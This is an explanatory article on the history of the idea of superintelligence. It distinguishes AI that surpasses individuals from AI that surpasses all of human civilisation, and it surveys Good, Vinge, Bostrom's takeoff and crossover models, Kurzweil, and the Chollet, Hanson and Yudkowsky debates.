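# Superintelligence as a rival to the whole of human civilisation: the concept and its history

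## Three meanings of "smarter than humans"

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human beings in intellectual ability. The idea goes back at least to the early 1960s. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, the heads of technology companies have used it to describe where AI research might lead, and many arguments about catastrophic risk depend on it. Writers differ, often without saying so, over which human beings the machine has to exceed. Most definitions require it to exceed the cleverest individual, but a stricter one requires it to exceed humanity as a whole, including its laboratories, companies and governments.

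"Smarter than humans" can mean that an AI system beats a typical person, every person taken singly, or all people working together. Suppose the world needs an antibiotic that kills bacteria in a new way. A competent chemist working alone could read the literature, propose some molecules and perhaps make a few of them. The best chemist alive would propose better molecules and drop the hopeless ones sooner. All the laboratories on Earth, working together, could screen millions of compounds, test the promising ones for toxicity and run trials in hospitals on several continents, with many candidates in progress at once. An AI system might outdo the competent chemist but not the best one, or outdo the best chemist but not all the laboratories together.

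An AI system that beats every person individually may still lose to them working together, because a group can produce far more than its best member. Suppose the drug requires 2,000 years of work at the best chemist's pace, the work divides evenly among any number of workers, and the AI system works twenty times as fast as the best chemist. The system then needs a century. Five thousand experts, each working half as fast as the best chemist, need less than ten months, so together they are 125 times as fast as the system. Real research divides less neatly, since some steps must wait for others, and this shrinks the group's advantage. A faster system would shrink it too, and a fast enough one would beat everyone together. Whether a system can do so therefore depends on how large its lead over each individual is, which can't be inferred from the fact that it has one.

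It is safer to infer that a machine that beats humanity at its best also beats the best human expert, since humanity can hand a task to that expert. This holds only if humanity actually does so. Large groups are worse than one person at some things, so a machine could beat a large committee without matching its best member.

The common terms match these claims only roughly. Artificial intelligence is the general name for computer systems that do tasks which once required a human mind, regardless of how the systems work or whether they have experiences. Much of it is narrow. A chess program, for example, only plays chess.

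Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. It is usually measured against a single person, though definitions differ on the level of ability required. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* (Scientific American, 2015), the neuroscientist Christof Koch compared it with an ordinary person, who can drive a car, talk about almost anything, sit on a jury and plan for a retirement decades away.

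In its individual sense, superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds even the best individual human in nearly every field. In its civilisation sense, it means AI that exceeds what humanity, or a very large group of experts, can achieve by working together. The biggest influence on the civilisation sense was a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Earlier definitions mostly compared the machine with one person.

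### The early definitions and their yardsticks

Later writers usually start from the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with people one at a time, including the best in each field. It became famous because of the argument Good built on it. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. *The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, credits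 Good with the basic argument and introduces it by asking what happens when machines become "more intelligent than humans", a phrase that fits any of the three claims.

Good used one man as the unit even when he estimated the machine's monetary value. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a "megakeynes", a million times as much, but conceded that its value might be negative, since it might also make the human race redundant. He was also answering B. V. Bowden, who had remarked on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man when the usual method of making human brains is easier. Good replied that whoever could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

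The argument for an intelligence explosion treats machine design as the work of one clever man, which overlooks the difference between individual and collective ability. By the late 1990s, according to Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), a new computer chip took about 400 engineers, and a modern chip factory could cost more than two billion dollars. A machine somewhat better than any one of those engineers would not necessarily out-design all 400, let alone the industry that supplies them. The argument could still hold if the machine joined the engineers instead of replacing them, ran in many copies, or was enormously better than each of them, as "far surpass" suggests. But each of these is a further assumption, and Good's definition leaves all of them open except perhaps the last.

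Three years earlier, Good had pictured something closer to a contest with the whole scientific profession. In Good (1962), *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, machines take on the hardest problems of science, medicine makes giant strides every month, and human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good thought machines could be linked so closely that it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. They would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through speech, which is slow. An editor of the volume added that some problems might hold out for a very long time even against a high-quality artificial intelligence, and that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. His later formal definition, however,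 compared the machine with a single clever man.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was vaguer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he forecast "entities with greater than human intelligence" without specifying whether they would exceed individuals or groups. He said he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's definition with approval, which suggests he meant smarter than any individual, but some of his own examples fit that standard badly. One of his four routes to superhuman intelligence is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users, so the superhuman entity includes some of the people it is supposed to exceed. He also proposed using computer networks to make human teams more effective than their members, and treating the team as a "combination organism". If exceeding any individual is enough,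 a good team is arguably superhuman already.

Vinge drew one distinction that bears on groups, between "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He illustrated the difference by asking whether a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would add up to any human insight. If not, a thousand dogs thinking for one year would presumably do no better, and a mind that stood to people as people stand to dogs might outdo any number of people. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say what such a mind would be like. Other writers use "strong" differently. The *Superintelligence* entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki for AI safety researchers applies it to any superintelligence that lacks the architecture of a human brain, regardless of whom it can beat.

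Bostrom gave the individual sense its standard wording. A version of his paper dated 10 December 1997, Bostrom (1997), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, among which it names social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. The definition leaves open what the intellect runs on, which could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. The wording later changed slightly, but the comparison was still with the best human brains. In Bostrom (1998), *FAQ*, the intellect "greatly outperforms" them, and in Bostrom (2009), *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine's annual question, it "vastly outperforms" them in every significant cognitive domain.

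A machine that met Bostrom's definition would have a breadth that no person has ever had, since no one is the best physicist, the best novelist and the best negotiator at once. It would have to beat the best human brains, but it would not have to beat the scientific community at the work that community does best. Bostrom comes close to saying this in the later text of the 1997 paper. He added there that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, although they can do things that no individual can, because they are not intellects and in many fields they perform much worse than one human brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for instance. So by 1998 Bostrom had recognised that groups have abilities beyond any individual's, but he treated these as something different from superintelligence.

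Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, instead compared machines with the whole human species. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date of a "profound and disruptive transformation" at 2045 and said that the machine intelligence created in that year would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". He based the comparison on calculations per second. He estimated that one brain performs about 10¹⁶, and multiplied this by ten billion, a round figure for the human population, to get 10²⁶.

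In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructed the rest of the book's argument. In this reconstruction, a thousand dollars buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new machines therefore add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, which equals the computing capacity of the whole human race. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars buys that much, and a year's production at the same level of spending has a billion times the capacity of the human race.

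AI Impacts objected that Kurzweil did not explain why computing would transform the world when it reached a billion times the capacity of all human brains, but not when it first matched that capacity in the early 2030s. It also noted that he compared all living brains with the machines built in one year, when he should have used all existing machines, though it thought this made little practical difference. Bostrom's estimates of the brain's computing power range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the total for humanity could vary by a factor of a thousand.

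A deeper problem with using Kurzweil's sum to measure what humanity can do is that it counts processing power and leaves out organisation. Ten billion people who never met could not design an antibiotic, yet they would have the same total as ten billion people with universities, markets and a shared scientific literature. The sum also leaves out software on the machine side, as Kurzweil knew. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he wrote that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" and that understanding how intelligence organises it matters even more. Kurzweil therefore compares machines with all of humanity, as the civilisation sense does, but does not measure what humanity achieves.

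Later authors have often blurred these meanings. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, criticise writers for using AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence interchangeably. Yet their glossary describes ultraintelligence as AI that surpasses "all human intelligence", whereas Good wrote of surpassing any man. They also report Bostrom's definition as superiority to humanity in one place and to the best human brains in another. The mistake is easy to make because "all human intelligence" can mean each person's intelligence or everyone's combined.

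At least one prominent forecast gives the two claims separate dates. PPC Land (2026) reported that the entrepreneur Elon Musk, speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026, said AI would become smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. He named 2030 or 2031 for AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively", in the words quoted by NDTV (2026). Musk offered these dates as guesses, which are no evidence that either is right. But the forecast makes sense only if surpassing any one person and surpassing everyone together are different achievements.

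### Scientific capacity and planning capacity

Comparing a superintelligence with all of humanity also requires specifying what they are competing at. Bostrom's definition from the 1990s covers practically every field, including social skills, but a contest with a civilisation makes no sense in some of them, as his example of conversation shows. The abilities that matter most for what a civilisation can bring about are planning and developing technology. In his 2009 answer, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to quickly develop technologies such as molecular manufacturing and self-replicating space probes, and to be "super-effective at creating plans and strategies". Koch similarly describes intelligence as a capacity "to plan and build".

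Scientific capacity means the ability to find out how the world works and to make new technology. For the antibiotic, it covers discovering which protein the bacterium cannot live without, finding a molecule that disables the protein, and inventing a process that makes the molecule by the tonne. This takes experiments as well as ideas, because nobody knows whether a theory is right until someone has tested it.

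Planning capacity is the ability to choose long courses of action and carry them out despite obstacles. A drug company, for example, has to decide which of forty candidate drugs to fund, put the trials in a workable order, and find another way when a trial fails or a factory closes. It also has to anticipate how people who stand in its way will respond, such as a rival with a competing drug or a regulator who refuses approval. Most long plans need changing many times before they succeed, so writing a good plan is the smaller part of the work.

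One ability often occurs without the other. A university laboratory may discover the molecule but not know how to bring it to patients, while a shipping company can carry out a ten-year programme across forty countries without learning anything new about nature.

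## Bostrom's scale, from one person to all of civilisation

Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, uses "superintelligence" in both the individual sense and the civilisation sense. In the second chapter, he defines it by comparison with human minds. In the fourth, on how fast a machine might rise beyond human level, he uses a scale that measures the machine against all of humanity. The two senses are easy to confuse, but a machine could meet the second chapter's definition long before it reached the upper part of the fourth chapter's scale.

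### The definition and the scale

Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as an intellect whose ability "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Like his definitions from the 1990s, this one doesn't specify how the intellect works. "Humans" could mean individuals or all people together, but Bostrom's explanations suggest he means individuals. For example, he describes an "engineering superintelligence" as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best current human minds at engineering. He notes that his definition is very similar to Good's, which uses a single clever man as the comparison.

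The scale appears in a diagram that plots the capability of the most advanced AI system against time. Its lowest level, the human baseline, is the intellectual capability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids of a developed country, such as a library and a computer. A machine that only just reached this level would be much less capable than a leading scientist.

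The next level, the civilisation baseline, is the "combined intellectual capability of all of humanity". Bostrom fixes both baselines at about their 2014 level, so neither moves if people later become more capable. Strong superintelligence is a level "vastly greater than contemporary humanity's combined intellectual wherewithal", though he puts no number on "vastly". Vinge had used "strong" for a better kind of mind, but Bostrom uses it only for a position on the scale.

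Bostrom calls the rise from the human baseline to strong superintelligence the takeoff. A fast takeoff would last minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Each ends only when the machine is far more intelligent than humanity as a whole, a much more demanding standard than the definition in the second chapter sets.

The diagram has no line for the best human expert, so a system could satisfy that definition and still fall well short of the civilisation baseline. For example, Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at computer speed, and that roughly equals an adult overall because its speed and memory make up for its ignorance. Within a few weeks it masters the Library of Congress. It now knows much more than any person and thinks vastly faster, and Bostrom calls it at least "weakly superintelligent".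 But the example doesn't imply that it could outdo all the world's laboratories at research.

A single line for humanity also hides differences between abilities such as science and planning. In a note on a similar diagram, Bostrom acknowledges that he draws intelligence as one quantity for simplicity, and later in the book he distinguishes several strategically important "superpowers". The word "combined" is also ambiguous, since it could mean humanity as it works now, with its rivalries and duplicated effort, or humanity organised as well as possible for the task, which would be much harder to beat.

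### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could be superintelligent: through speed, numbers or the quality of its thinking. Some of these would take a system past the civilisation baseline more easily than others.

Bostrom describes a speed superintelligence as one that can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a simulation built from a detailed scan of someone's brain. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

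Even that would not guarantee a win over civilisation. A mind running a million times faster than a person does as many hours of thinking as a million people. About seven billion people were alive in 2014, so humanity would have had 7,000 hours for each of the machine's. Most of humanity's hours do not go into research, and a single mind loses no time explaining itself to colleagues, so the real gap would be smaller and might close altogether. The fast mind's advantage is clearest in work whose steps must be done in order, such as a long calculation, because extra people are little help there.

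A fast mind has less of an advantage when it has to wait for the physical world. In *Superintelligence 6* (2014), Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on Bostrom's book, reports the technology writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would speed up progress only modestly, since progress would soon depend on slower processes. A new antibiotic, for instance, still has to act on bacteria that grow at their own pace and on patients who take weeks to recover. Bostrom suggests that a very fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects, or would act through tiny machines, since small limbs can move faster than large ones. That would speed up some experiments, but it would not help patients recover faster.

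Bostrom also doubts that a human-like mind could work for thousands of subjective years without psychological trouble. If its memory were no larger than a person's, it would eventually have to forget one thing for each new thing it learned, and it could never hold the expertise of every profession at once. An AI system with a different design might avoid both problems.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, in many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Bostrom counts companies, academic communities, countries and even humankind as loosely defined cognitive systems, so no present human group qualifies. Humanity would still not qualify if it had 50% more people, or if schools taught six hours of lessons in four. Of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, only the collective form must by definition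 outperform human civilisation as a whole.

To illustrate what collective superintelligence would require, Bostrom describes MegaEarth, a planet with the Earth's present communication technology and a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a genius on the level of Newton or Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 such geniuses living at once. Bostrom expects new ideas and technologies to appear there "at a furious pace". He counts its civilisation as a collective superintelligence even though its inhabitants are no cleverer than people on Earth.

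Grace's *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a post on the book's third chapter, drew a long argument about whether having more people helps that much. One participant noted that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, and that a far larger scientific profession has not produced proportionately more such figures. Using four lists of significant advances, this participant estimated that advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, and blamed the way science is organised, saying that researchers cannot read, let alone absorb, most of what their colleagues publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easier discoveries. The figures alone don't show which explanation is right, but the answer matters for MegaEarth. If organisation is the obstacle, most of the 700,000 geniuses would go unheard. If the easy discoveries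 are running out, MegaEarth would still advance much faster than the Earth, but would reach the harder problems sooner.

Grace argued that a fast system can do whatever a comparable collective can, at least as well. A collective needs work it can divide, and its members have to spend time communicating. Someone who thinks ten times faster finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one. Groups benefit from varied knowledge and approaches, but Grace thought a single fast system could vary its approach too. Her argument depends heavily on the system and the collective being comparable. To match humanity head for head, one mind would have to run about seven billion times faster than a human, a speed-up thousands of times greater than the largest in Bostrom's examples.

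Bostrom describes a quality superintelligence as "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He observes that elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, and that ants live in large, well-ordered societies, yet none of these animals can follow an abstract argument. He attributes the human ability to do so to particular features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

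This form is the most direct way for one mind to surpass a civilisation. Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could match *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He expects that no number of ordinary people could solve some problems, mainly those with many interlocking parts that can't be solved or checked separately. These may include some scientific breakthroughs and some kinds of strategy. Quality matters less for work that divides easily, such as Bostrom's examples of building a space shuttle and running a hamburger franchise. A brilliant mind that thought no faster than a person could not do the work of thousands of engineers by itself, so it might surpass humanity in theoretical physics but fall far short of it in aerospace.

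A system that lacked speed or numbers could try to acquire them. Given time, any form of superintelligence could develop the technology to create the others, an ability Bostrom calls its indirect reach. He points out that present-day humanity has the same indirect reach, provided that people can eventually build a superintelligence of some kind, but a superintelligence would develop the technology sooner. How much sooner depends on how fast a system can improve, which Bostrom takes up in the fourth chapter.

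### The growth equation and the crossover

Bostrom's model of improvement has two terms:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so an hour of a skilled engineer's work counts for more than a novice's. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to improve the system by a given amount. It can change as the work proceeds. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy to find, the middle is hard, and the last pieces are easy again because so few places remain.

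Optimisation power comes from three sources. One is the system itself, which may be able to improve its own design. The others are the project that is building it and the rest of the world, which might contribute better chips or published research. In symbols, with I for intelligence and R for recalcitrance:

dI/dt = (O_system + O_project + O_world) / R

The crossover is the point at which O_system exceeds the sum of O_project and O_world. After that, most of the system's improvement comes from its own work. Bostrom adds that the change may be gradual, with the system outperforming its outside researchers on one design task after another.

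The forum post *What is optimization power, formally?* complains that Bostrom's book defines optimisation power only through the other terms of the equation, which are equally vague. This is a little harsh, since Bostrom does say that the term refers to "quality-weighted design effort". But he gives no way to measure that effort, and he concedes that the equation is merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its parts. The equation can be used to work out what follows from a given set of assumptions, but not to make a forecast without them.

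An example with invented numbers shows how the crossover happens. The human baseline is 4 units of capability and the civilisation baseline is 1,000. Outside researchers contribute a constant 60 units of effort a year. The system uses all its capability to improve itself, so its own effort equals its capability. Recalcitrance stays at 4, so it takes four units of effort to add one unit of capability. For simplicity, effort changes only at the start of each year.

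| Start of year | System's capability and own effort | Outside effort | Total effort | Capability gained during the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 60 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 25 |
| 4 | 65 | 60 | 125 | 31 |
| 5 | 96 | 60 | 156 | 39 |
| 13 | 871 | 60 | 931 | 233 |
| 14 | 1,104 | 60 | 1,164 | 291 |

In the first year, outsiders do almost all the work of improving the system. Its capability passes 60 during the third year, and by the start of the fourth it has reached the crossover, where it contributes more than they do. It passes the civilisation baseline about ten years later, during the thirteenth year. If it had contributed nothing to its own improvement, it would have gained 15 units a year and taken more than 66 years to pass the baseline.

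Recalcitrance stays constant in this example, and growth approaches an exponential curve. Bostrom also describes a more dramatic case, in which each gain makes the next one easier, so recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to capability. He supposes that constant outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. The formula gives an infinite value at 18 months, which cannot happen. Bostrom expects the assumption about recalcitrance to fail as the system approaches the physical limits of computing, if not before. He offers the case only as an illustration, and its speed comes entirely from that assumption.

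The crossover and the civilisation baseline are different points. A system reaches the baseline when it can equal everything humanity can do, whereas the crossover only requires it to contribute more to its own improvement than people do, and most people work on other things, such as growing food or treating patients. Even a very large project leaves out most of humanity. Bostrom's example of an unusually concentrated project is the Manhattan Project, which brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos to build the atomic bomb.

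The abilities involved differ too. The crossover depends only on skill at designing AI, so a system might reach it while still poor at diplomacy or medicine. If all of humanity worked on improving a single system, the crossover and the civilisation baseline would roughly coincide. In the example above, outside effort would rise from 60 to 1,000, and the system would have to reach the civilisation baseline before it contributed as much as everyone else.

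### Grace's objections

Bostrom concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace set out his argument in ten steps, added the assumptions it seemed to need, and said she did not think it held. She found the part about getting from human level to the crossover the most doubtful. Bostrom argues that a human-level system would attract money and researchers, which would raise optimisation power, and that recalcitrance would probably stay level or fall. Grace thought that to conclude the system would then reach the crossover within minutes or years, he also had to assume either that such conditions alone produce explosive growth or that the crossover is close to human level.

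She used Google to show how far away it could be. If the company makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their working time, and the next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. To get strong feedback, Google would have to supply nearly everything its employees depend on, including organising their thoughts and driving their cars. An AI project likewise depends on chips, electricity and other people's research. The comparison fits less well for a system that can do the researchers' own work, since this is the largest part of what they contribute to a better design. But the system would still have to do more of that work than everyone else put together.

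Grace also looked for evidence that attention speeds up a technology. She chose renewable energy before knowing what the data would show. Public funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but she saw surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress, some of which followed almost straight lines. She presented this as only one quick comparison, but it suggests that a surge of money may increase nominal effort without speeding up improvement by much.

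Comments under the post questioned Bostrom's case for low recalcitrance, which rests partly on the idea that a human-level machine could improve rapidly by reading the internet or running on more computers. One commenter asked why its builders would have waited until then to do either. A machine that reads quickly would presumably have read most of the internet before reaching human level, and a project that could gain from cheap hardware would already have bought it. Someone replied that a less capable machine might be unable to understand text at all, so the benefit would arrive suddenly, but conceded that this sudden change would need its own explanation. Later practice supports the sceptic on reading, at least, since developers trained large language models on much of the public web while the models were still well below human level in most kinds of work.

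Another commenter called Bostrom's case for a fast takeoff insufficient, but stressed that the conclusion could still be true. Many technologies attract more effort as interest in them grows, yet their projects do not become large enough to rival the rest of the world. To show that AI is different, Bostrom needed to estimate how much the effort would grow and where the crossover lies, and he did neither.

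The discussion also raised a problem with the scale. Bostrom's baselines are fixed at 2014 levels, but people acquire better tools and institutions over time, so one participant thought the lines on the diagram should slope upwards. The participant argued that in a slow takeoff, teams of people with AI tools might themselves reach strong superintelligence by 2014 standards.

Freezing the baselines answers part of this. It gives "as capable as humanity" a fixed meaning, so people writing decades apart can discuss the same level, and a machine cannot fall short of it because its own inventions have made people more capable. Over short periods, freezing also makes little practical difference. Bostrom estimates that humanity's total capacity grows by perhaps a couple of per cent a year. At 2 per cent, humanity in 2026 would be about 27 per cent above the 2014 civilisation baseline, which is small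 compared with the vast lead that strong superintelligence requires. Over a century, however, the same rate multiplies capacity by about seven, and AI tools could make growth much faster. A machine could then pass the 2014 baseline and still lose to the people alive at the time. Judging who would win therefore requires comparing the machine with those people and whatever tools they have.

The crossover has no such fixed level, because it depends on how much effort outsiders are contributing at the time. A comment in the discussion pointed out that a system could therefore reach strong superintelligence before the crossover. If better tools, including other AI systems, raised the outside effort in the earlier example from 60 units to 20,000, a system with a capability of 10,000 would be at ten times the civilisation baseline but doing only a third of the work on its own improvement.

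## What a civilisation can do that no single person can

The civilisation baseline of 1,000 units in that example is invented, because nobody knows how to measure humanity's combined intellectual capability. Listing its parts is easier, and official counts exist for some of them.

### The parts of civilisation's capacity

Nearly 8.2 billion people were alive in mid-2024, according to Foxen's *Growing or shrinking?* (2024). Very few of them do research. The UN Statistics Division's *Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of full-time-equivalent researchers in 2023 at 1,486 per million people, counting two people who each spend half their working time on research as one. In a population of about 8.1 billion that year, this is equivalent to some 12 million full-time researchers, or about one for every 670 people. The world spent 1.92 per cent of its economic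 output on research and development.

The research workforce is growing quickly. An earlier count by UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, put it at 8.8 million in 2018, according to Science|Business' *Number of scientists worldwide reaches 8.8M* (2021). The newer UN figures imply that it grew by 4.4 per cent a year between 2015 and 2023, or about 41 per cent in total. Bostrom assumed that humanity's capacity as a whole would grow by only a couple of per cent a year. His 2014 baseline may therefore have gone out of date faster for science than for other things, unless each new researcher adds less than earlier ones did.

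Large numbers of people help mainly because they can divide the labour. Developing and producing a new antibiotic takes microbiologists, chemists, toxicologists, statisticians and people who can run a factory, and nobody lives long enough to become expert in all these trades.

These experts also start from what earlier generations found out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Even the cleverest person in 1517 could not have recognised the design of a modern air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how temperature and pressure are related.

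Institutions such as universities, companies and scientific journals let people who have never met fund, check and build on one another's work. They also let projects outlive the people who started them. Instruments reveal things that nobody could find out by thinking alone. For example, even a brilliant medieval physician could not have discovered bacteria without a microscope.

A civilisation's researchers, shared knowledge and instruments depend on one another. Without journals, twelve million researchers would spend much of their time rediscovering the same things, and a microscope is of little use to someone who has never heard of cells.

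### Shared knowledge or better brains

Some researchers think human power comes mainly from the knowledge people share and accumulate, while others give more weight to the quality of human brains.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, the know-how that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Part of his evidence is the fate of explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior and tried to live on nardoo, a fern that Aboriginal people made into flour. They did not know the whole method of preparing it and wasted away while eating it. They were presumably as intelligent as the people around them but had not inherited the local knowledge. Henrich calls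 a population whose members learn from one another a "collective brain", which becomes more powerful as it connects more people.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, took a similar view in a 2017 essay against the possibility of an intelligence explosion. He wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing, little to learn and few intellectual problems to practise on. Chollet also argued that if a better brain were enough, people with exceptionally high IQs would already have solved the major open problems and gained great power. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI, and thought that one such AI could no more build its successor alone than one person could. In an interview, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he added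 that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a similar conclusion using economic arguments. He and Yudkowsky debated it for years, and MIRI collected their exchanges in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky summarises Hanson's position in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), though he notes that Hanson had not confirmed the summary. In this summary, no single AI system is likely to matter much next to an economy of more than seven billion people, so most progress in AI comes from the world economy, even after machines reach human level. AI systems gradually take over more of the world's mental work, and growth speeds up as they do. Hanson predicted that the economy would eventually double in size every month to every year, but no one system would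 outgrow all the others.

Yudkowsky thinks this underrates brains. In his reply to Chollet, he argues that the failure of the smartest chimpanzees to build rockets doesn't show that no human can reach the Moon. All humans have nearly the same brain, he says, and even Einstein's was not a hundred times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster. He concludes that we can learn little from the differences between humans about what a very different mind could do.

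Yudkowsky also uses the board game Go to argue that a machine need not depend on humanity's accumulated knowledge. People developed their understanding of Go over many generations, and even a very talented player who had to reinvent the game alone could not beat a professional. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game from scratch in three days by playing against itself and became far better than any human. He sees no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake human knowledge of scientific method in the same way. But Go has exact rules, so a program can play millions of games entirely inside a computer. Nobody can test an antibiotic that way, because we only partly know the rules that determine how a patient's body will respond.

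Chollet claimed that brains were never a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in which AI researchers think 1,000 times faster but their computers stay the same. He guessed that progress might then be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. Both men accept that bottlenecks exist, but neither offers a measurement that would settle whether they cancel most of the gain from better minds, as Chollet expects, or leave a large gain, as Yudkowsky expects.

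The historical evidence doesn't settle it either. Human power has grown enormously in the last 10,000 years while human brains have changed little, which favours Henrich and Chollet. Yudkowsky's view is supported by the comparison with chimpanzees, which have smaller brains than people and have achieved far less. But chimpanzees also accumulate much less culture, partly because human brains are better at learning from others. Better brains could therefore explain how people came to share so much knowledge, and that knowledge could explain why people today are more powerful than their ancestors.

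If shared knowledge matters most, a machine needs much more than superior reasoning to surpass civilisation. It can easily acquire written knowledge by reading, but it also needs factories, instruments, people willing to cooperate, and laboratory skills that nobody has written down. Meanwhile, everyone else will be using AI tools of their own. If better brains matter most, a sufficiently good mind could find ways around many of these obstacles, and the size of the human population would be a poor guide to how hard humanity is to beat.

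### How much thinking reaches a problem

Yudkowsky's second reason for thinking civilisation is easier to surpass than it looks is that groups waste most of their members' thinking. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he starts, much as Kurzweil does, by estimating that all of humanity performs about 10²⁶ operations per second. He then lists reasons why little of this goes to any given scientific problem. Most people are not scientists, and most scientists work on other problems. Scientists also sleep, attend meetings and spend years in school learning what others already know. They have to explain their ideas in words, and their listeners have to work those ideas out again.

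The rough calculation below shows how quickly such losses add up. The first two rows use the population and researcher counts given earlier, and the fractions after that are invented.

| What remains after each step | Equivalent number of minds thinking day and night |
|---|---|
| Everyone alive | 8,100,000,000 |
| Researchers only | 12,000,000 |
| One researcher in a hundred works on the problem | 120,000 |
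| Each works 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours | 27,000 |
| Half of those hours go to the problem itself | 14,000 |
| Half of that work duplicates someone else's | 7,000 |

On these assumptions, a machine would have to match 7,000 tireless minds, less than a millionth of the population, to equal humanity's work on the problem. Yudkowsky doesn't put a number on the total loss, but he suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to compete. He concludes that "a moderately well-designed AI could overshadow the power of human civilization".

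He thinks brains are wasteful even when they concentrate. The chess program Deep Rybka 3.0 played far better than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while performing 2.8 billion operations per second. Kurzweil estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the program used less than a three-millionth of the computing power Kasparov had available. But a chess program does only one thing, and a system that had to do all of science might not be nearly as efficient.

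The calculation also leaves out many people research depends on, such as technicians, power-station workers and the farmers who feed everyone. Yudkowsky expects a version of this objection from Hanson, that AI systems would have to spend most of their time supporting themselves, as people do. He answers that a person has to bring a whole brain to even the dullest job, while an AI system could do simple paid work with a small part of its computing power. Hanson could reply that many AI systems would compete for such work and drive down the pay. Yudkowsky's answer is convincing only if one system is well ahead of its rivals, which is one of the points in dispute.

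His evidence from the history of science is less direct. He judged that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had increased greatly, so an extra decade seemed much more valuable than extra people. He admitted that he was judging most fields from a great distance. Chollet likewise thought that scientific progress had been roughly linear despite the growing effort, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent times.

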